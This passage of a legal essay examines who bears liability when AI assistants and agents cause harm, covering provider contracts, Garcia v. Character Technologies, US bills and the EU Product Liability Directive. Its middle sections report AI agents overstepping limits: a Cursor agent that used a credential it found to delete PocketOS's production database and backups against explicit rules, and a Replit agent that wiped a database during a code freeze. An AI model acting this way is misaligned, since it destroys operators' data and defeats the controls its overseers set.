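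Much of the difference comes from who has the relevant knowledge. The provider chose the training data, and a shop cannot tell whether a paragraph from the model copies somebody's book. But the shop knows its own refund rules, while the provider has never heard of the shop.

The provider also has its own reasons to take over a copyright case. Whether it may train on protected works is largely the same legal question in every case, so a badly defended case against a small business could set a precedent that harms the provider everywhere. Under Anthropic's terms, the company that pays under an indemnity controls the defence. A dispute over one shop's kettle returns would not set a precedent that matters to a provider.

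Covering wrong answers would also bring many more claims than covering copyright suits, because few shops will face a copyright suit over their assistant's replies but every assistant gives some wrong answers. A provider that covered them would in effect insure every shop that used its model against mistakes about refunds, including shops that never wrote down a refund policy. The provider would struggle to check the claims, and the shops would have less reason to test their assistants.

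These arguments are weaker when the operator did everything asked of it. If the assistant's instructions contain the 30-day limit but the model's answer gives 60, the shop has already supplied what it knows about its own business. Only the provider can retrain the model to follow instructions more reliably, and it can measure how often the model fails across thousands of businesses. It could, for example, promise a maximum error rate on an agreed set of test questions without insuring any operator's refund policy. None of the three standard contracts contains such a promise.

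Even the copyright promise has similar limits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude cases where the account holder ignored OpenAI's filters, modified the output or knew that it probably infringed. They also exclude trademark claims over the use of outputs in trade. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with other technology. A shop's assistant always combines the model with the shop's own software, so the parties could argue about which of them caused an infringement.

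Customer-service vendors have come closest to guaranteeing results through their prices. Intercom, which sells an assistant called Fin, began charging US$0.99 per resolved conversation in 2023, and a conversation could count as resolved if the shopper left without asking for more help. A vendor paid this way earns nothing when its assistant hands a difficult question to staff, but it earns 99 cents when a shopper leaves wrongly believing that she has 60 days. If a conversation fails, the vendor may lose its fee, which is far less than the £80 the shopper may lose by relying on a bad answer.

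Operators have no better protection against needless refusals. If an assistant refuses returns that the shop's policy allows and shoppers go elsewhere, the shop loses revenue, and Anthropic's terms explicitly exclude liability for lost revenue.

### Recovering CA$1.3 million

Suppose an airline's assistant tells customers they can claim a bereavement fare after their trip. Before anyone notices, 2,000 customers rely on the answer, and the airline has to pay each of them CA$650, about what Jake Moffatt was awarded, for a total of CA$1.3 million. The airline has paid its model provider CA$60,000 over the past year, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees.

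The cap matters only if the airline first shows that the provider broke a promise or was careless. An "as is" contract contains few promises to break, and the airline's own agreement to check the outputs would count against it in a negligence claim.

The airline must also show that its loss is direct. It would argue that compensating misled customers is the most natural result of a wrong answer from a customer-service assistant. The provider would reply that the loss arises from the airline's separate dealings with its passengers, and US courts often treat such losses as consequential. Anthropic's list of excluded losses does not mention payments to customers, but the list only gives examples, so the exclusion may still cover them.

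| Outcome | Airline recovers (CA$) | Airline bears (CA$) |
|---|---|---|
| The contract excludes the claim | 0 | 1,300,000 |
| Claim allowed, one year's fees as the cap | 60,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Claim allowed, but the error came after only three months of service | 15,000 | 1,285,000 |
| Claim allowed, negotiated cap of five years' fees | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity for wrong answers | 1,300,000 | 0 |

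If the airline wins under the standard cap, it recovers 4.6% of its loss, or CA$30 per customer. Operators would have to pay for the arbitration first, so many would not bother to claim.

The difference between CA$0 and CA$60,000 therefore matters much less than how long the error lasts. The cap covers 92 customers. If the airline had noticed the error after 90 customers, it would have owed CA$58,500, and a successful claim could have covered all of it. After the 92nd customer, the airline bears the full cost of each additional one unless it has insurance.

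As the third row of the table shows, caps based on past fees are lowest when the assistant is new. That is also when the operator knows least about how it behaves. An operator with some bargaining power could ask for a fixed minimum instead, such as the fees expected for the whole first year.

An intermediate vendor makes recovery even harder. Suppose a vendor runs assistants for 40 airlines on one account, and a change to the underlying model causes the same mistake at all of them. The provider's liability cap covers all claims under its agreement with the vendor, so the 40 claims have to share one year's fees. Each airline may have a separate cap with the vendor, so the vendor could owe much more in total than it can recover from the provider. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the remedy in OpenAI's agreement is to cancel with notice, and account holders have five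 business days to decide.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The airline's loss came from having to pay other people, but in April 2026 an AI agent directly harmed the business that was using it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes PocketOS, the small company he founded. Rental businesses, most of which rent out cars, use its software to manage bookings and payments and keep track of vehicles. Crane says that some "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

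PocketOS used Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to work on its software. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by using another credential it had found and deleting a storage area at Railway, the company's cloud host. That area held the live database and the latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

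Nobody had asked the agent to delete the data. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's configuration, and Cursor had its own safeguards. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action without being asked. It added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called this a written confession. The reply is better evidence of what the rules were than of why the agent broke them, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, as it would any other text, and the explanation is not a reliable account of what led to the deletion.

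The most recent backup PocketOS could find was three months old, so the rental companies at first lost three months of reservations and new customer accounts. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete.

That left the disruption in between. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, gives an outage of 30 hours. That figure may come from the subtitle of Crane's post, which mentions "a 30-hour timeline" of events. A timeline of that length does not necessarily mean the system was down throughout.

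The case resembled one from July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that an agent from the toolmaker Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. So the risk was public knowledge by the time PocketOS lost its data. Information Age also mentions a study from February 2026 in which researchers from several American universities gave agents access to files and email accounts, and some of the agents took destructive actions. These earlier reports would make it harder for any company in the chain, including PocketOS, to call the accident unforeseeable.

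### What the companies said

Crane blamed both Cursor, the toolmaker, and Railway, the host. He argued that PocketOS had used the best model available, through the most heavily marketed coding tool, with explicit safety rules, as vendors tell developers to do. He thought Railway's failures were "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they were built into the platform and affected its other clients. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and it stored the backups with the data. Its documentation disclosed the backup arrangement, but Crane had not known about it. Critics on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

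Four days after the deletion, Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request carried valid credentials, so Railway's system carried it out as it would a request from any other program. But he also acknowledged weaknesses on Railway's side. The credential gave access to the whole account, and Railway's process had not made it obvious that narrower ones were available. A person who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, and now delays backup deletions too.

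When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic about their role in the incident, but their contracts already set out their legal positions. Anysphere's terms make users "solely responsible" for the effects of code that runs automatically, and Anthropic's make no promise about outputs.

### Why PocketOS depended on its contracts

The legal routes open to a misled customer or an injured stranger are of little use to PocketOS because, like the appliance shop whose assistant pays out forbidden refunds, it is a business whose loss is mainly financial. Some courts might treat lost data as damaged property, but that would be an uncertain basis for a claim. Cursor had not misled PocketOS about something like a refund rule, although Crane did criticise Anysphere's earlier statements about safety. If PocketOS could show that one of those statements was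 false and that it chose Cursor because of it, it might have a claim for misrepresentation.

If California law applied, AB 316 would stop Anysphere from blaming the agent's autonomy, but Anysphere has better defences in its terms and in the access that PocketOS's own machines gave the agent.

If PocketOS was on Anysphere's standard terms, the most it could recover was six months' fees or US$100, whichever was greater. A company paying US$200 a month could recover up to US$1,200. Larger clients can sign a separate master agreement, which replaces the standard terms. If PocketOS had turned on automatic execution, it might have no claim, because it would have explicitly accepted the risk of data loss.

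PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, since it used Claude through Cursor. Any claim under Anthropic's terms would belong to Anysphere, Cursor's maker, and those terms exclude liability for lost data. PocketOS does have a contract with Railway, its host, and a better argument that Railway was careless, because Railway has publicly described the weaknesses of its old design. But Railway's overview of its terms also lists limits on warranties and caps on damages.

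PocketOS had given the agent rules, and by the agent's own account it broke them. In the appliance shop's 60-day case, that would be a reason to hold the firms that built the assistant liable. Under Anysphere's terms it makes almost no difference, because the user bears the risk of automatic execution whether or not it wrote careful rules.

PocketOS also had obligations to the rental companies as their vendor. A renter who arrived to collect a car that no longer appeared in the system would complain to the rental company, which could try to recover its costs from PocketOS, subject to their contract. PocketOS could then recover no more than a few months' software fees from its own vendors, because their contracts capped liability. Railway's recovery of the data probably helped PocketOS more than any of its contracts could have.

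Anysphere has also been in the operator's position. The AI Incident Database lists an April 2025 incident in which the company's own support bot reportedly invented a login policy for Cursor, and users cancelled their subscriptions. If the bot used an outside model on terms like Anthropic's, Anysphere could not have recovered that income from the model's provider, because the terms exclude lost revenue.

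### Who should carry the risk?

One objection to these terms is that they put the risk on companies that cannot test the model properly. An operator can try questions on the model but cannot inspect its training, and the provider can change the model after the operator has tested it. A small business also has to accept the contract as written. The duty to check outputs is hard to reconcile with how providers and vendors sell these products, because an operator that checked everything would save little by using them. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, cited by Information Age, 86% expected AI agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year. Rubrik sells security software and benefits from such worries, but the result suggests that many operators doubt they can control what the contracts make them responsible for.

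Providers can argue first that the operator knows how it uses the model. The operator decides whether an assistant answers questions about opening hours or pays out refunds, and whether an agent can reach a live database. A model provider charges about the same for a poem as for a promise that costs the operator CA$650. If the provider had to cover that loss, it would raise prices for everybody or forbid the riskier uses. The operator can cap refunds or require staff to approve them without knowing how the model works.

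Under OpenAI's service terms, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including its purchases. They must also provide oversight appropriate to the possible consequences. Cloud hosts are adding similar language. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* clarifies who is responsible when AI acts on a client's account, including when the AI is a third-party tool that the client connected.

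This argument is convincing about access. PocketOS could have kept powerful credentials away from the agent and stored a backup elsewhere without knowing how Claude works. Its failure to do so would have been a reasonable basis for reducing its compensation. But that failure does not explain why the compensation should be close to zero when the agent had also broken a clear instruction, or why a toolmaker that offers automatic execution as a feature should bear almost none of the loss when it goes wrong.

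The argument from access also applies to the host. Railway could add a delay to every deletion for all its clients, and it did so within days. Otherwise, each client would have had to discover the gap for itself. When one company can remove a risk for everyone that easily, there is a good case for making it bear more of the loss, but a cap of a few months' fees limits how much it bears. Railway made the change anyway, after a great many potential clients had read a complaint on social media. An operator whose assistant misquotes a refund period is unlikely to attract that much attention, so it has to rely on the contract terms it negotiated before the mistake.

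## Garcia v. Character Technologies and product liability in the United States

The contract between a model provider and an operator doesn't bind a stranger whom the assistant injures. If the law treats the AI as a defective product, the scalded guest can sue the provider directly, in some cases without having to prove carelessness. The best-known American ruling on this comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about the death of a 14-year-old boy.

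### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Most states recognise three kinds of defect.

A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. If one kettle in ten thousand leaves the factory with a loose handle, the maker is liable for the burns it causes, even if the maker's quality control was excellent. Suppose the vendor instructed the appliance shop's assistant never to call a cracked kettle safe, and the assistant called one safe anyway. The guest could argue that the assistant, like the kettle with the loose handle, departed from its maker's intended design. If a court agreed, the vendor could not use its test results as a defence.

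The vendor would reply that every copy of its software is identical, and that software which generates a new answer each time will sometimes break an instruction. That is probably the better argument. The loose handle differs from the blueprint, and an inspector could have found it. No single copy of the assistant is faulty in that way, and a tendency that every copy shares is a matter of design.

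A **design defect** makes the whole product line unsafe. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015, and the state's courts ask mainly whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Where the requirement applies, a broken rule helps the claimant because it often suggests an alternative design. For example, the vendor could have sent every question about a damaged appliance to staff, or programmed a fixed reply. If the assistant issues forbidden refunds, the vendor could have enforced the refund limit in the payment software, where it applies whatever the model writes.

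**Failure to warn** makes a company liable for leaving out a warning that would have prevented the harm. The vendor might have failed to tell the shop that the model sometimes ignores written instructions. This claim would be difficult for an operator because model providers already warn in their terms that outputs may be wrong. Under Florida law, someone who never read the label, or who already knew of the danger, cannot hold the company liable for an inadequate warning.

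### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, many of them based on fictional people. Character Technologies trained the model and ran the app, so it was both model provider and operator. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier developed the chatbot model LaMDA at Google.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023. She alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and that his mental health declined. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

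Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and offered characters that insisted they were real people. Some characters presented themselves as therapists. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Her case was therefore mostly about rules the company had never set, unlike the guest's, which would be about a rule the assistant broke.

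The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. As in Starbuck's suit against Google, the judge had to take the claimant's account as true for this purpose. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest continue. Nobody had to prove the facts at trial.

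### Is a chatbot app a product?

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, which would have ended the strict liability claims. Florida's leading authority on product liability gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but it does not define "product". American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected claims that a violent video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book caused someone to kill or die.

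Conway separated the content from the software that delivers it. She relied partly on a 2022 Florida decision about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the app's design rather than from any idea in it. In Garcia's case, Conway classed the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, and the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms as design choices. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

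This distinction is hard to maintain for software whose main function is to write text. Garcia's own example of a human mannerism was that characters typed stammers and noises like "Uhm", which are themselves words. A lawyer can also redescribe nearly any harmful sentence as a failure to prevent it. For example, "The assistant said the cracked kettle was safe" is a complaint about content, but it can be restated as a complaint about design: "The vendor built an assistant with no safeguard for questions about damaged appliances." The distinction still has some effect, because the guest must identify a missing safeguard, which she could not do if no sensible precaution would have prevented the answer.

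Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and Conway held that releasing the app to the public could meet that test.

### The speech defence

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as an earlier case had let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the characters' output was speech.

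Character Technologies relied on comparisons with video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway objected that it had not explained how a chatbot resembled them. Courts protect video games because the games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters, and the company never said why words "strung together" by a language model do the same. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether a person makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to an AI.

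Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at this stage, so a better-argued First Amendment defence could still succeed elsewhere. That defence would do little for a company whose refund assistant misled a customer, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements.

### Google as the maker of a component

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component, as a tyre company supplies a car maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a part that was not defective if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the finished product and the combination was defective.

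Conway agreed with Google that it would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing hardware. Conway found that these allegations, taken as true, were enough to support the claim that Google had supplied a component.

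Conway also allowed a second claim against Google, for aiding and abetting. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to research by Google's own employees on the dangers of such models. She also alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety policies. Google's sensible precaution was thus used as evidence against it, as was the Hamm clinic's repair of its chatbot.

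A Google spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic.

The theory matters to model providers because it takes away their usual defence that they are too remote from the injured person. OpenAI has no contract with the appliance shop's customers and does not choose what the shop's assistant does, but a component maker can still be liable to the person injured.

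Garcia alleged that Google was much more involved than a provider that only sells standard access to a model. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts how the start-up grew out of Google and then partly returned to it through a licence, the rehiring of key engineers and cloud services. Conway contrasted the case with one in which a seat maker had designed seats together with a car company. That was not enough to make the seat maker liable, since most parts are designed to fit into something. A provider whose engineers adapt a model for one hospital's assistant would be more exposed than one that sells the same access to everybody. Without that involvement, the guest would have to argue that the model itself was defective, for example because it follows safety instructions less reliably than competing models. A provider with an indemnity like OpenAI's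 could pass the cost to the vendor.

### How the case ended

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the other cases came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the terms did not appear in any of the court documents. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

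So no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. Other judges may follow her reasoning, but they don't have to.

### The suits against OpenAI

Private claimants have brought similar cases against OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco, alleging a design defect and a failure to warn. OpenAI denied responsibility. By October 2026, the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

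On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) covers a further accusation, about AI agents that break into computer systems. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. As of early December, the states' claims about ChatGPT were still allegations.

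The eight states rely on their consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), which lets them avoid the hardest questions in *Garcia*. A state that accuses a company of deceiving the public about a chatbot's safety does not have to prove that the chatbot is a product, and it can usually seek penalties without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. A similar strategy has already won $942 million from Meta. However, the penalties normally go to the state rather than to injured families.

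### What the Character.AI bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several.

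A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Anyone with an injury claim has to submit it in the bankruptcy case and wait for a share of whatever the company's assets raise. Secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid first. Injured people usually rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid invoices.

Character.AI has little money to divide among its creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. After an auction, the company chose Smirks and Pangs as the buyer for its app, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the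 cash part of that bid at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The two deals would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the stated debts even without new injury claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Suppose $10 million were left for unsecured creditors with claims totaling $100 million. A family with a valid claim for $5 million would receive $500,000, unless the company's insurance covered more.

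The family could not normally pursue the new owner for the rest. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims as far as the law allows. The app can therefore continue under Smirks and Pangs while claims over past injuries stay with the old company.

The halt does not ordinarily protect other defendants, such as Google. For anyone the January settlements do not cover, the component theory against Google may now be worth more than the claim against the company that ran the app. The founders are also possible defendants, though they disputed that a Florida court had jurisdiction over them, and Conway had not finally decided the point.

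State regulators keep more of their power, because bankruptcy law generally lets them continue to enforce safety and consumer laws, though not to collect money judgments. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general notified the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18.

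### Why a wrong refund promise falls outside

In most states, a product liability claim would fail for the customer who believed she had 60 days to return her kettle. She has lost only money, and the *economic loss rule* excludes purely financial losses from product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court said that contract law is better suited to such losses because buyers and sellers can bargain over who bears them. The rule also applies to shoppers, even though they do not bargain over a chatbot.

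She would also have trouble under *Garcia*. She complains that the information was wrong, which puts her claim on the content side of Conway's line. She could point to a missing safeguard, such as a check of every refund answer against the returns page, but she would still have lost money rather than suffered an injury.

Other claims remain open to her. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2013 that the economic loss rule applies only to product liability, so in that state it does not block a misrepresentation claim like Jake Moffatt's. A claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, one of those that survived in Garcia, would also suit her better than a defect claim. It requires a deceptive act, causation and actual damages, and a lost refund can count as damage.

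### Three proposals in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *AI LEAD Act*. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the system. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

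The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected behaviours that appear in the system. An assistant's failure to follow its rules would therefore be a design problem, and the guest would not need to argue about loose handles. She would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though the drafting leaves unclear whether she could avoid this by relying only on strict liability. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from a defect.

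The bill's definition of "harm" includes financial injury, which is a large change from the present rule. The 60-day customer could in principle sue under it, and 500 customers could sue together and ask for their lawyers' fees. They would still have to show carelessness or a broken promise, because a wrong refund period is very unlikely to count as "unreasonably dangerous".

A business that deploys someone else's system would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Writing a refund policy into an assistant built for that purpose would count as neither. If the guest sued both the vendor and the shop, the court would have to dismiss the shop on request, provided the vendor was before the court and able to pay. If the vendor was insolvent, as Character Technologies is, the shop would take its place and could owe everything the vendor would have owed.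 The shop could then seek reimbursement from the vendor, but it would recover little from a bankrupt firm.

The dismissal rule applies to lawsuits under the bill. A customer could still bring a misrepresentation claim under state law, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict. The shop would probably argue that they conflict.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights, ruled out a court or a procedure, or unreasonably limited liability. This would threaten the liability caps in providers' contracts and probably their arbitration clauses. But only individuals and attorneys general could sue under the bill, although its headings refer to harm to businesses. PocketOS, the software company whose database an AI agent deleted, could not. At most, the company might use the bill to challenge the cap on a state-law claim.

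Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The bill would cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier.

Two newer proposals respond to AI agents that act on their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold a developer liable for harm even if it had been careful.

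| | AI LEAD Act | Hawley–Murphy bill | CLAIM Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems as products | Models' hacking skills | Harm caused by developers' AI |
| Does reasonable care protect the developer? | Yes for design and warnings, no if the system is defective and unreasonably dangerous | Yes, if its limits were reasonable | No |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

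### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, takes the same position.

*Garcia* supports them up to a point. A judge applied decades-old product law to a chatbot seven months after Garcia sued, and the defendants settled eight months later. This did not require a legislature to predict that teenagers would form attachments to AI characters, which a statute written in 2022 would probably have missed. However, the settlement was secret, so other developers could not learn from it what a reasonably safe app looks like. The threat of liability also does little to restrain a company that cannot pay.

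Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a different objection. He told Bloomberg that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Suppose the appliance shop's assistant finds a rival's password in a forwarded email and uses it to cancel the rival's orders. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and neither the shop nor the vendor intended this. The rival has lost only money, which rules out product liability and makes a negligence claim difficult. It also has no contract with anyone involved, and nobody made a false statement to it.

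If a clerk had done the same, the clerk would be liable, and quite possibly the shop would be vicariously liable too. Vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong, so the shop could escape liability by replacing the clerk with software. California's AB 316 would stop the shop from using the assistant's autonomy as a defense, but the rival would still need a valid claim.

Defenders of existing law can reply that careful people are often not liable for accidents, and that a shop that lets its assistant use any password it finds is not careful. A court considering the PocketOS deletion might well agree. But that reply becomes weaker as agents improve and companies adopt every sensible precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

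The gap Weil describes is real but narrower than the quotation suggests. The shop's customers usually have a contract or a false statement to rely on, and the scalded guest can claim for a bodily injury. The people left without a remedy are strangers who lose only money because of a careful company's agent. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help them, because a developer that set reasonable limits would not be liable. The AI LEAD Act would help an individual who could show that the system was unreasonably dangerous, but not a company like the rival shop. Trahan's draft comes closest to helping them, because liability under it would not depend on how careful the developer had been.

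## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

European legislators have decided that AI systems are products, a question Congress is still debating. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies strict liability to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

The EU corrected that date in May 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which also appears in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Since the 1985 rules cover only products from before 9 December, an assistant launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive.

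### Software as a product

The Directive's preamble lists AI systems as examples of software. Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's phone or on a server she reaches through a web page. The Hangzhou court required proof of fault because it classed a chat app as a service, but a German court could hardly do the same under the Directive.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds an assistant on an exempt model, the vendor is liable for the model's defects, but the model's makers are not. Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. The Directive's preamble supports that view, because it generally treats software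 as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose the appliance shop is in Germany and launches its assistant in January 2027. The vendor is a manufacturer because it developed the assistant. A company is also a manufacturer if it has a product designed or made for it, or if it presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. The shop commissioned its assistant and put its logo on the chat window, so it probably qualifies on both grounds.

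A shop that rents a finished assistant could argue more convincingly that its logo identifies the shop, not the maker of the software, particularly if the chat window also shows the vendor's name. But in 2022, in a case under the 1985 directive about a Philips coffee machine made by a subsidiary, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's logo on a product is enough to make it the producer, even if the company does nothing else to present itself as the maker. Whether a logo on a web page brands the chatbot in the same way is an open question.

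The shop can also become a manufacturer by making a *substantial modification*. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, this means a change that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, that alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and that creates or increases a danger. Typing "30 days" into the refund settings doesn't count, because the vendor expects shops to do that. Letting a refund assistant advise people about damaged appliances without the vendor's consent probably would be a substantial modification. The shop would then be liable unless it proved that the defect was in a part it had not changed. The AI LEAD Act, the bill before the US Senate, would not normally make a shop liable for commissioning or branding an assistant, so operators are more exposed in Europe.

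Januschewsky's example of a business that merely uses AI is a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser is not a manufacturer because she supplies no product to anyone, though she remains liable for mistakes in her letters under the ordinary rules. This reasoning does not extend to a business that builds its own tool, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

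The model provider supplies a *component*, a term that covers intangible items connected to a product. It is liable if the model was defective, made the assistant defective, and became part of the assistant with the vendor's agreement. The scalded guest would not have to show that the provider's engineers had worked on the assistant, which is what Megan Garcia alleged about Google and Character.AI. However, the provider is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the assistant's design. It would argue that a vendor who uses a general-purpose model to serve customers with cracked kettles has to add its own safeguards.

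| Company | Why it could be liable to the guest | Its most promising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | It developed the assistant | The assistant was as safe as people can expect |
| Shop | It commissioned, branded or substantially modified the assistant | It rented a finished assistant that carried the vendor's name |
| Model provider | It made a defective component | The assistant's design caused the defect |
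| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | The importer did not bring this product to the EU market |
| Distributor | It cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month | It names one |

### What makes an assistant defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the vendor instructed the assistant never to call a cracked kettle safe, and the assistant called one safe anyway. An American court might have to decide whether this was a manufacturing defect or a design defect, while a European court would ask only whether an assistant that gives such answers is safe enough.

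Courts consider a product's instructions and presentation, but under the directive's preamble, a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" cannot make an otherwise defective assistant safe. Companies must also expect some careless use, for instance by children or distracted people.

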